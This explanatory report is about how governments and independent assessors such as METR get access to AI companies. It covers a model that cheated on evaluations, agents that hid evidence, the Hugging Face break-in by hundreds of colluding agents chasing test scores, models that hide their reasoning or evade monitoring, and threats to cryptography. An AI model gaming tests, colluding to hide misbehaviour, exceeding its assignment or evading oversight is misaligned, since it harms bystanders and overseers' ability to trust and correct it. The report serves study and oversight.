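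### Good access and no clear measurement

In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol to test, along with the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. METR still could not measure the model's time horizon. The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with its standard set-up, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

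METR made a third estimate by leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated. This gave 71 hours, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The 95% interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

The problem was with the tests, so more access would not have fixed it. METR needed longer tasks on which the model could not cheat, and OpenAI was not withholding a better value for the same measurement. OpenAI's private benchmark scores were more useful and helped METR reach its conclusion.

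OpenAI also shared reports of incidents from its internal use of the model. Some were unpleasant, such as the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR still found the reports reassuring on balance, because OpenAI had caught and disclosed the incidents, which suggested that it would also catch something worse. METR added that it might worry more if a future model showed far fewer such problems, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

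This makes incident reports hard to interpret. The number of incidents a company reports depends on both how often its model misbehaves and how carefully the company looks. To separate the two, an assessor has to know how the company looks for incidents. METR thinks this requires deep access to internal systems, which a normal pre-release test does not provide.

### Internal use

Public evidence is thinnest for models that companies use internally, and METR reached its most worrying conclusions when it reviewed internal use. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models from February and March 2026. METR judged that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission, but not the means to make it highly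 robust against countermeasures. METR also used system cards and other public sources, so it is hard to say how much of this conclusion came from access, though outsiders could not have tested the internal models at all.

METR then spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace.

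An outsider could have arrived at a similar number. The doubling time of METR's time horizons, which cover models from many companies, had fallen from about seven months to about 3.6, and

7 / 3.6 ≈ 1.9

The two figures measure different things, so their agreement may be partly luck. METR learned more from the private evidence about what caused the acceleration. With Anthropic's data, it could say confidently that faster growth in computing was not the explanation, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Public data cannot separate these causes, which matter for forecasting because if AI is speeding up its own development, better models should speed it up further, whereas an acceleration driven by computing power would slow when the money or the chips ran out.

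The estimate was still very uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to combine it. In Nye's terms, METR had obtained the secrets and found that part of the question was a mystery. Readers of the assessment had less to go on than METR did, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

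METR used the same access to check what Anthropic had told the public in its August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. Publicly, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

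The public sentence was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close the call was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Private evidence came closer to overturning a conclusion in this review than in any other published review. Readers of either the public or the private report would have reached the same conclusion about whether the July models were likely to cause a catastrophe, but reading the private report might have changed someone's decision about whether it was time for stronger precautions.

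### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly and gave more details in early August in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. But outsiders could not read the agents' reasoning or messages to each other.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days with access to private evidence, and published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them had found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack.

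The incident involved hundreds of agents working together, so it shows that a company can lose control of a whole group. A break-in by a single agent would show only that one copy of a model can misbehave and has the skill to do damage. The investigators found that the agents reached some goals that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. A safety test that examines one agent at a time would not reveal this behavior.

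According to Wijk and colleagues, the AI agents that hacked a data-hosting company during a test mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. An outsider who heard about the hack would probably have suspected them of looking for the answers instead. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it went beyond their assignment.

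The agents were trying to get a good score, not to gain power or escape, which weakens the case that they had dangerous long-term goals. It is still worrying that they were willing to attack an uninvolved company for something as trivial as a test score. The motive also affects the remedy, because a company that thought its agents were after the answers might store the answers more securely, which would do nothing about impossible tasks.

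In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators, who was already used to thinking about such risks, called the incident "a major warning shot".

The investigation also shows how much the length of access matters. OpenAI originally planned for two days but invited the investigators back twice, the second time to give them more complete records after they had pointed out gaps. They didn't realise until the third visit that a recurring word in the messages, which they had taken for a phase of a project, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. They also had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

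The investigation did not cover some important topics, including earlier incidents during training, a later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned fixes. The investigators could establish what the agents did and the reasons the agents gave, but not why OpenAI's training had produced agents that behaved this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's countermeasures would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

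### Why the record may mislead

In the four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports listed in the table, private evidence never overturned the overall conclusion. But four is a very small sample, and even if private evidence overturned one conclusion in five, four reviews would still include no reversals about 41% of the time. The cases are also not independent, since two concern the same model and all four concern the same company.

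Nearly all the evidence also comes from one reviewer, METR. A group with other expertise might have noticed different things in the same files, and METR did not deeply investigate the link between automated AI research and other sciences because it lacked the relevant knowledge. METR takes no payment from the companies, but it accepts free use of their models, worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation, and it needs them to invite it back. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that not wanting to discourage future invitations influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted the kind of access that US investigators get after a plane crash.

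The companies in this record agreed to take part. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR did 12 in partnership with the developer, always OpenAI or Anthropic, and three on DeepSeek and Alibaba models without the developer's involvement. A company that expects an embarrassing result has less reason to invite a reviewer, so private evidence at companies that refuse may be worse than anything METR has seen.

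The depth of access also varied a great deal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Two weeks later, METR published the results of its eleven weeks with Anthropic's data and staff. A deeper review might find surprises that a light one misses.

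The largest bias in this record probably comes from the models' low risk. Opus 4 could not reliably do tasks that took more than tens of minutes, so it was far from posing most of the dangers, and hardly any fact in Anthropic's files could have changed that. Private evidence is most likely to change a conclusion when a model is close to a threshold. The November 2026 review is the only one of the four in which METR thought a model might have crossed a threshold, and also the one in which the private version of the report differed most from what the public had read.

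## When the missing facts are state secrets

METR could read Anthropic's full risk report and question its staff, but the company never had some of the facts that bear on AI risk. Anthropic doesn't know everything that makes a nuclear weapon work, whether a foreign government has secretly copied its models, or which codes its own government can already break. Governments may know these things, but they classify most of what they know about them.

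### Testing what a model knows about nuclear weapons

A company that asks its model how to build a nuclear weapon can't reliably grade the answer, because much of the design knowledge is classified. Its staff may not be able to tell a correct answer from a mistake stated confidently, and they may overlook a dull-looking detail that a weapons programme would struggle to find. An outside physicist without security clearance would have the same difficulty, and one with clearance could not explain what was wrong with the answer.

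In April 2024 Anthropic therefore began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *nuclear safeguards for ai* describes how the two divided the work so that each could keep its secrets. NNSA staff spent a year in a secure environment trying to get dangerous information out of Claude. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy, written at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

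To test the classifier without showing users' conversations to the government, Anthropic took examples from the NNSA and generated artificial ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), results released in August 2025 showed that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

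Since every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed, these figures also show what the test contained:

share of harmful prompts = (100 − 96.2) / (100 − 94.8) ≈ 73%

Only about 80 of 300 prompts would then have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would make no mistakes on 80 of them about 45% of the time, so the perfect score does not rule out such an error rate. In real use, nearly all conversations about nuclear topics are harmless. If 100 out of 100,000 were harmful, this classifier would catch about 95 of them and also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Anthropic did get false alarms after launch, when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, identified them as being about the news.

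An outsider can do this arithmetic but cannot check whether the NNSA's list covers the right things. Anthropic also did not publish what the NNSA had concluded about Claude itself, so the public knows how well the filter works but not how much the model behind it could help a weapons programme.

Testing AI models for chemical and biological risks depends less on classified knowledge, because much of the science is in open journals and many experts have no security clearance. In May 2024 AISI reported that several models answered more than 600 private, expert-written questions in chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. Governments may still know things about past weapons programmes that would change which answers count as dangerous.

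### Foreign AI programmes, stolen models and attackers

AI companies learn about attackers mainly when the attackers use their models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had tricked Claude into thinking it was doing defensive security testing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also invented some results, so the attackers had to check its work.

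Anthropic could see what the group did with Claude, but not what it did elsewhere. Intercepted messages might reveal who gave the orders or show that the group had run another campaign with an open-weight model on its own computers, where no company would notice.

| Question | What companies and public tests can show | What classified reporting could add |
|---|---|---|
| How capable are foreign models? | Test results for released models | Results for unreleased models, and military plans for them |
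| Has anyone stolen a model's weights? | Signs of a break-in on the company's own systems | A copy running abroad, or officials discussing one |
| How do attackers use AI? | Misuse of the company's own models | Attacks using open-weight or stolen models, and who ordered them |

Public tests of released foreign models can be quite informative. In July 2026 AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 never achieved the most severe kind of attack on any of 41 flaws in a piece of browser software, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. K3 took over a simulated corporate network in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible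 with a true rate as high as about 45%. The testers had also switched off the closed models' safeguards, so they were comparing maximum ability rather than what a customer could get.

If open-weight models were as good as the best closed ones, a hostile state would gain little by stealing a closed one. The gap between 20 flaws and none in these results suggests that a thief would have gained a great deal in July 2026. An assessor can therefore judge from public evidence that theft would matter, without knowing whether it has happened. The company may not know either if its monitoring missed the break-in, and the thief has good reason to keep quiet.

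Intelligence agencies sometimes publish their conclusions without the secret reporting behind them. The US agencies' *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025 judged that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that over the next two years AI would almost certainly make parts of cyberattacks more effective and make attacks more frequent and intense.

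In March 2026, the NCSC gave evidence that was easier to check. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the best public models had gone in 18 months from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per attempt. None finished it, and their attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

By June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, was warning that the timeline "is not years, it is months", as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies also said organisations had months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

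The two warnings are not independent, because the companies had probably read the agencies' statement and the agencies may have relied on the companies' test results. But a hospital deciding whether to improve its defences would have made the same choice after reading either. It would gain more from a secret report that attackers had chosen it as a target or were already inside its network. Agencies sometimes publish such details. In October 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, joined the FBI in describing how attackers linked to the Chinese government combine automated and hands-on methods.

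Governments also know some things about American models that the companies' customers don't. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei names no source for this. If it is true, an outsider who notices that a model is late may not know whether the company or the government held it back.

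### The weaknesses that AI found in cryptography

Cryptography keeps bank logins, messages and medical records private online. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of finding the two primes whose product is a given very large number, while elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem. A large quantum computer could solve both, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved post-quantum replacements that use other mathematics.

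In late 2026 it became clear that AI might weaken some older cryptographic methods before quantum computers do. According to the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They had told the government promptly, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they found the weaknesses.

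Anthropic had been much more open in the summer. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, an attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES attack was a subtler speed-up and harder to check, but experts could at least examine it.

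The most important missing fact about the December findings may be the number of steps an attack would need. Cryptographers call a method "broken" if an attack needs fewer steps than the method was supposed to require, even if nobody could carry out the attack. P-256, an elliptic curve that much of the internet uses, should take about 2¹²⁸ steps to defeat. Suppose an attacker can do a billion billion steps a second. An attack that needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take about 40,000 years, while one that needs 2⁸⁰ would take two weeks. Cryptographers would call P-256 broken in either case, but only the second attack would be an emergency.

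### The request to pause

On 2 December the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately told operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat", as quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

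Both descriptions can be true. Adversaries are already storing encrypted messages, hoping to read them later, which matters much more for military secrets than for most other messages. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA also told these operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that many websites use.

A day later *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied it by the next day (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also describes a request to pause, and adds that Google had told the government of similar progress. The companies had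 not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

The companies announced no pause in their joint statement. They said they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. On 7 December, *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the NSA was still considering limits.

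The companies' statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner. Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing a weakness while others repair the affected systems, but she objects to slowing the research itself. Cryptography has become trustworthy largely because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it. She also argues that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies, so a pause would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

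The companies' account gives her second argument some support. If two companies separately found weaknesses within months, a third might too, although the companies did not say whether they had found the same ones. But both have models and computing power that few rivals can match, and a rival could save time by stealing their work.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that organisations need 12 months to replace the weak methods. A foreign laboratory would need 18 months to develop a practical attack alone, but only six if it stole advanced American research. A pause would then help, because there would be less to steal and defenders would finish in time. If the foreign laboratory needed only six months even without stealing anything, a pause would protect no one, and defenders would lose the chance to learn how serious the weakness was. The argument for a pause therefore depends on how far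 behind foreign laboratories are and how likely theft is, which the NSA may know and Goldwasser probably doesn't.

### What a citizen without access can conclude

It is reasonable to believe the weaknesses exist. Tsai quotes a report in The Register that UK officials have confirmed an undisclosed discovery. AI companies may benefit from stories about how powerful their models are, but Anthropic and OpenAI are also paying to replace their own cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes a mathematical cryptographer who called the NSA's warning "quite rare", which makes it stronger evidence than a routine warning would be.

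Outsiders can also make a fair guess about which methods are affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, does this in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026). He infers from the NSA's published guidance and its earlier recommendations that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA and a larger curve might be good enough for a while.

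*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects other clues. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. NIST named no algorithm. Schneier's source and Prince's briefing may go back to the same few people, so readers should not count them as separate confirmations, the mistake analysts may have made about Iraq. Valsorda's inference is more useful to outsiders because anyone can check his reasoning against the guidance.

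The clues do not show how urgent the problem is. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories and should treat the change as a strategic priority, not an emergency. Other experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

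Whether an organisation needs the secret details depends on what it is protecting. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for quantum computers that also works here. Let x be the number of years that data must stay private, y the years needed to replace the cryptography, and z the years until someone can break the old method. The organisation is already late if

x + y > z

A hospital that must protect records for 20 years and needs two years to upgrade is late unless the old method will last at least 22 years. Nobody can promise that, so the hospital should start now whatever the companies found. A delivery firm whose data are worthless after a week, and which needs one year to upgrade, would benefit from knowing how far away an attack is. If it is ten years away, the firm can wait for its next planned upgrade, but if it is one year away, the firm has to start immediately.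 Acting on the worst case has drawbacks, since Soghoian warns that rushed upgrades can take important systems down. Most individuals can only install updates when they arrive.

Sometimes it is enough to wait for the facts to be published. In November, rumours spread that Anthropic had found a devastating weakness in lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had privately shared its research with several cryptographers. *Nature* ran a story on 26 November, and Anthropic published the research on the 30th. A review group of respected cryptographers found no practical break in any standard in use. Knodel concludes that commentators should have waited, which was good advice when publication was days away. But the companies have given no date for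 publishing the other findings.

A citizen judging whether the NSA should influence this research must also consider whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses. Soghoian points out that the NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and that the public knows almost nothing about which codes they have broken since the Second World War. If the NSA had been using the weaknesses to read foreign messages, a pause might protect that source of intelligence as well as the public. Nothing published so far shows that it did, and only people with access to classified information can say. Soghoian wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in any decision to keep such a weakness secret.

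## Choosing how much access a government should have to AI companies

Governments have to decide whether to restrict a model, order better safeguards or prepare for an accident, and AI companies hold many of the facts that would inform these decisions. Officials could ask for a short summary every three months, or they could ask to work in the company's offices with access to most areas. Researchers call such an arrangement structured access if it specifies who sees what, how they see it and under which safeguards. Deeper access costs more and creates new risks. A government should therefore check whether the missing fact could change its decision, and then ask for the least access that would supply it.

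### Reports and documents

Regular reports are the lightest form of access. In them, a company tells officials which models it has, how it uses them and how it judges the risks. Officials can learn what the company has officially decided, such as who has the power to stop a release. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that such arrangements change slowly. A review of them therefore stays accurate longer than a test of a model, which a new jailbreak can make outdated.

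Reports take little staff time and expose few secrets, but the company chooses the wording. In its public risk report of August 2026, for example, Anthropic did not reveal how close it thought AI had come to doubling the pace of its research. A company also can't report a problem that it hasn't noticed. Reports go out of date quickly too, because at the pace METR measured in November 2026, time horizons grow tenfold in a year.

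A power to request documents lets officials check the records behind a company's report. They can compare a release checklist with the company's policy, or read the questions in a staff survey instead of a summary of the answers. They can also check a random sample instead of reading everything. Suppose a company broke its own rules in 5% of its safety decisions. An official who picks 20 decision records at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one breach, and one who picks 60 has a 95% chance. This works only if the decisions were written down and the company provides a complete list of them to pick from. No report existed on Anthropic's hacking incident of January 2026, so a document request could not have uncovered one.

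Companies object that their documents contain trade secrets, which is true of some documents. A rival could use a training method or a computing plan immediately, but would gain little from a release checklist. Businesses already have ways to share sensitive documents. When one company considers buying another, it may use a "clean team" of people who can read the confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar arrangements for AI, such as letting a few auditors read certain files at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. Privacy law and export controls may still limit who can see some of the material.

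Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors do. How much it should count depends on how often companies with nothing to hide refuse. Suppose 10% of companies have a serious problem, and that 60% of those and 30% of the others would refuse a request for training records. A refusal then raises the probability of a problem only from 10% to 18%. Protecting trade secrets well makes a refusal more informative, because companies with nothing to hide have less reason to refuse. If a secure reading room lowered the refusal rates to 50% among companies with a serious problem and 5% among the others, a refusal would raise the probability to 53%.

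### Testing the model

Officials can test a model by sending it tasks over the internet, much as a paying customer would, but often before its release. These tests can show whether the product as sold helps people carry out a cyberattack and whether its safeguards have obvious flaws. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit that relies mainly on such tests and lasts from a few weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000.

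A refusal during such a test doesn't show whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge or is only declining to share it. The company may also change the model's filters or tools after the test, in which case the result describes a system no longer in use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also objects to the timing of outside tests, which have usually been done on the final version of a model shortly before its release. The break-in at Hugging Face happened much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

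Testers learn more if the company switches off the safeguards or supplies a version of the model trained to comply with every request. They can then estimate what a thief could do with the model. If the company also lets them read the raw reasoning, they can look for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose. The four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* let METR read their internal models' raw reasoning. Testers also need some documents about training to judge whether such reasoning is honest.

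A model without safeguards is also the kind attackers would most want, and every organisation with access to it is another target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used it to run up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it considered both near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

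At least two frontier developers have also had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues, so keeping assessors out would not make the secrets safe. The important question is how much risk assessors would add, which depends on how they are given access. They rarely need their own copy of a model, because they can use the company's computers under supervision. They could also run their tests in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that prevents the company from seeing the tests and the assessors from copying the model. Anthropic and AISI have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

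Officials may also lack the skills to use what they see. Someone who runs a hacking test with poor tools may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless, and a model's raw reasoning can mislead readers who don't know the company's jargon. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A government can hire specialists, as the UK did for AISI, or rely on private auditors, though it would still need enough experts of its own to recognise a bad audit. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees US accounting firms.

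### Interviews and resident inspectors

Staff interviews can reveal how people make decisions in practice. For example, a policy may give the safety team a veto that its members know nobody has dared to use. Interviews take hours instead of weeks, and officials don't need to copy anything. But employees may shade their answers out of loyalty or worry about their jobs, or they may be mistaken. Early explanations can also need revision, as Anthropic's first explanation of the hacking incidents did. Officials can reduce these problems by interviewing people separately, protecting whistleblowers and comparing the answers with the records.

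Resident inspectors work inside the organisation they inspect. At American nuclear power stations, for example, inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have an office on site. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular employees and forbid the operator from warning staff that an inspector has arrived. US law also lets bank examiners question a bank's officers under oath.

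*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites both industries as precedents for embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. The evaluators can follow up a surprising finding the same day, and they see the monitoring, permissions and habits that surround a model as well as the model itself. If an accident happens, they already know the systems and have permission to inspect them.

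Brundage and colleagues estimate that continuous audits could cost several million dollars a year, which is little for a company like Anthropic, which took in $1 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. The larger burdens are that audits take safety staff away from other work and expose secrets that evaluators come across by accident. To protect such secrets, Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting the evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off the premises and making them wait before they join a rival.

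An inspector who spends years with the same people may start to see things their way. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this has already happened to METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks many of its staff would fail the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. He also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has.

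The objection about authority is hard to answer while access is voluntary. Evaluators' ties to companies vary in strength, and METR has published findings that embarrassed the companies that gave it access, but a reader can't know what it would have published if it didn't need their invitations. Government inspectors would not need an invitation, though they might still hope for a job at the company. They would also come from the same small group of specialists, so strict rules on ties would leave fewer people to choose from. Nuclear regulators limit how long an inspector can stay at one plant, and a government could do the same at AI companies.

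### The least access that answers a question

| Question | Least access that can answer it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release, and on what grounds? | Regular reports | Practice differs from policy |
| Did the company follow its own rules for a particular release? | Documents on request | Missing records |
| Can the product as sold help someone carry out a cyberattack? | Tests through an interface | A user with better tools gets further |
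| What could a thief do with the model? | Tests without safeguards | Weak testing understates the model's ability |
| Did the model underperform on purpose? | Tests with visible reasoning, plus documents on training | The model has learned to hide its reasoning |
| Do managers overrule safety staff? | Staff interviews | Staff are loyal, afraid or mistaken |
| Do safeguards on internal models work every day, or only during reviews? | Resident inspectors | Inspectors grow too close to the company |
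| Has the company secretly trained a large model? | Resident inspectors with full records of computing use | False records or undeclared chips |
| What will the next generation of models be able to do? | None | Nobody knows yet |

The forms of access are listed in order of how far they reach into the company, but those that reach further don't always reveal more. An inspector who works in the company's office but can't run the model will learn less about its hacking skill than a remote tester who can. A government deciding whether to order better protection against theft of the model needs to know what a thief would gain, and a month of testing the model with its safeguards off may be enough to find out.

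Checking for secret training, for example, requires extensive access because an inspector has to account for all the company's computing. Suppose the company has 100,000 chips, which provide 9 million chip-days in 90 days, and its records account for 8.1 million. The missing 900,000 chip-days could be idle time or poor record-keeping, but they would also be enough to run 10,000 chips for the whole period. If the company has no other chips, any secret training run used at most 900,000 chip-days. An inspector couldn't establish that limit from a document about a single model or a test of it.

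### Proposals for looking inside

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, argued that AI was moving too fast for traditional policymaking and that governments should build the capacity to measure it continuously. Few people were proposing inspectors at the time, and Clark had just co-founded Anthropic. The paper recommended that officials track AI systems' capabilities and effects on society so that governments would notice harmful products or strategically important advances early. Whittlestone and Clark suggested pilot projects that included checking whom AI datasets represented, analysing where research came from and holding competitions to measure progress in areas that mattered for policy.

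Governments could do most of this with published research and products on sale. The proposal suited a time when companies and universities published much of their best work. It is still a good way to learn what released models can do and how people use them, but it would miss models that companies never release.

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research recommended that companies write a system card before using a powerful new model internally and tell selected government agencies about its capabilities, test results and safety measures. Companies and governments would also prepare joint emergency plans in case the other protections failed. Inside the company, one team would monitor how staff used the model, and a board would oversee decisions about it.

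The paper addresses its recommendations to companies and suggests that governments could offer them energy supplies and better security in return for information. It also found that new laws might not always be necessary, because most definitions of "deploy" in the more than 20 passed or proposed US and EU legal texts it surveyed could be read to cover internal use. A company could dispute that reading in court, so a government that wants to cover internal models would do better to state that in the law. In the same spring, METR advised the US government to prepare rules requiring companies to report training runs and deployments above a certain size, and to measure how far the leading developers had automated their research.

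Brundage and colleagues went further in January 2026 and proposed auditing whole companies. An accurate audit of one product can still mislead, because a company also has internal research models, special versions for customers and tools with wider permissions. The auditors would therefore examine the company's models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. The plan has four assurance levels, which indicate how far readers can rely on the result.

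| Level | Typical length | Main access | Can detect | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Interface to several versions, visible reasoning, a few internal facts | Abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in safeguards | Deliberate concealment, undisclosed systems |
| 2, moderate | Months | Part of the model's workings, full safety cases, samples of logs, staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
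| 3, high | Years | All models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspection of chips, unannounced visits by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

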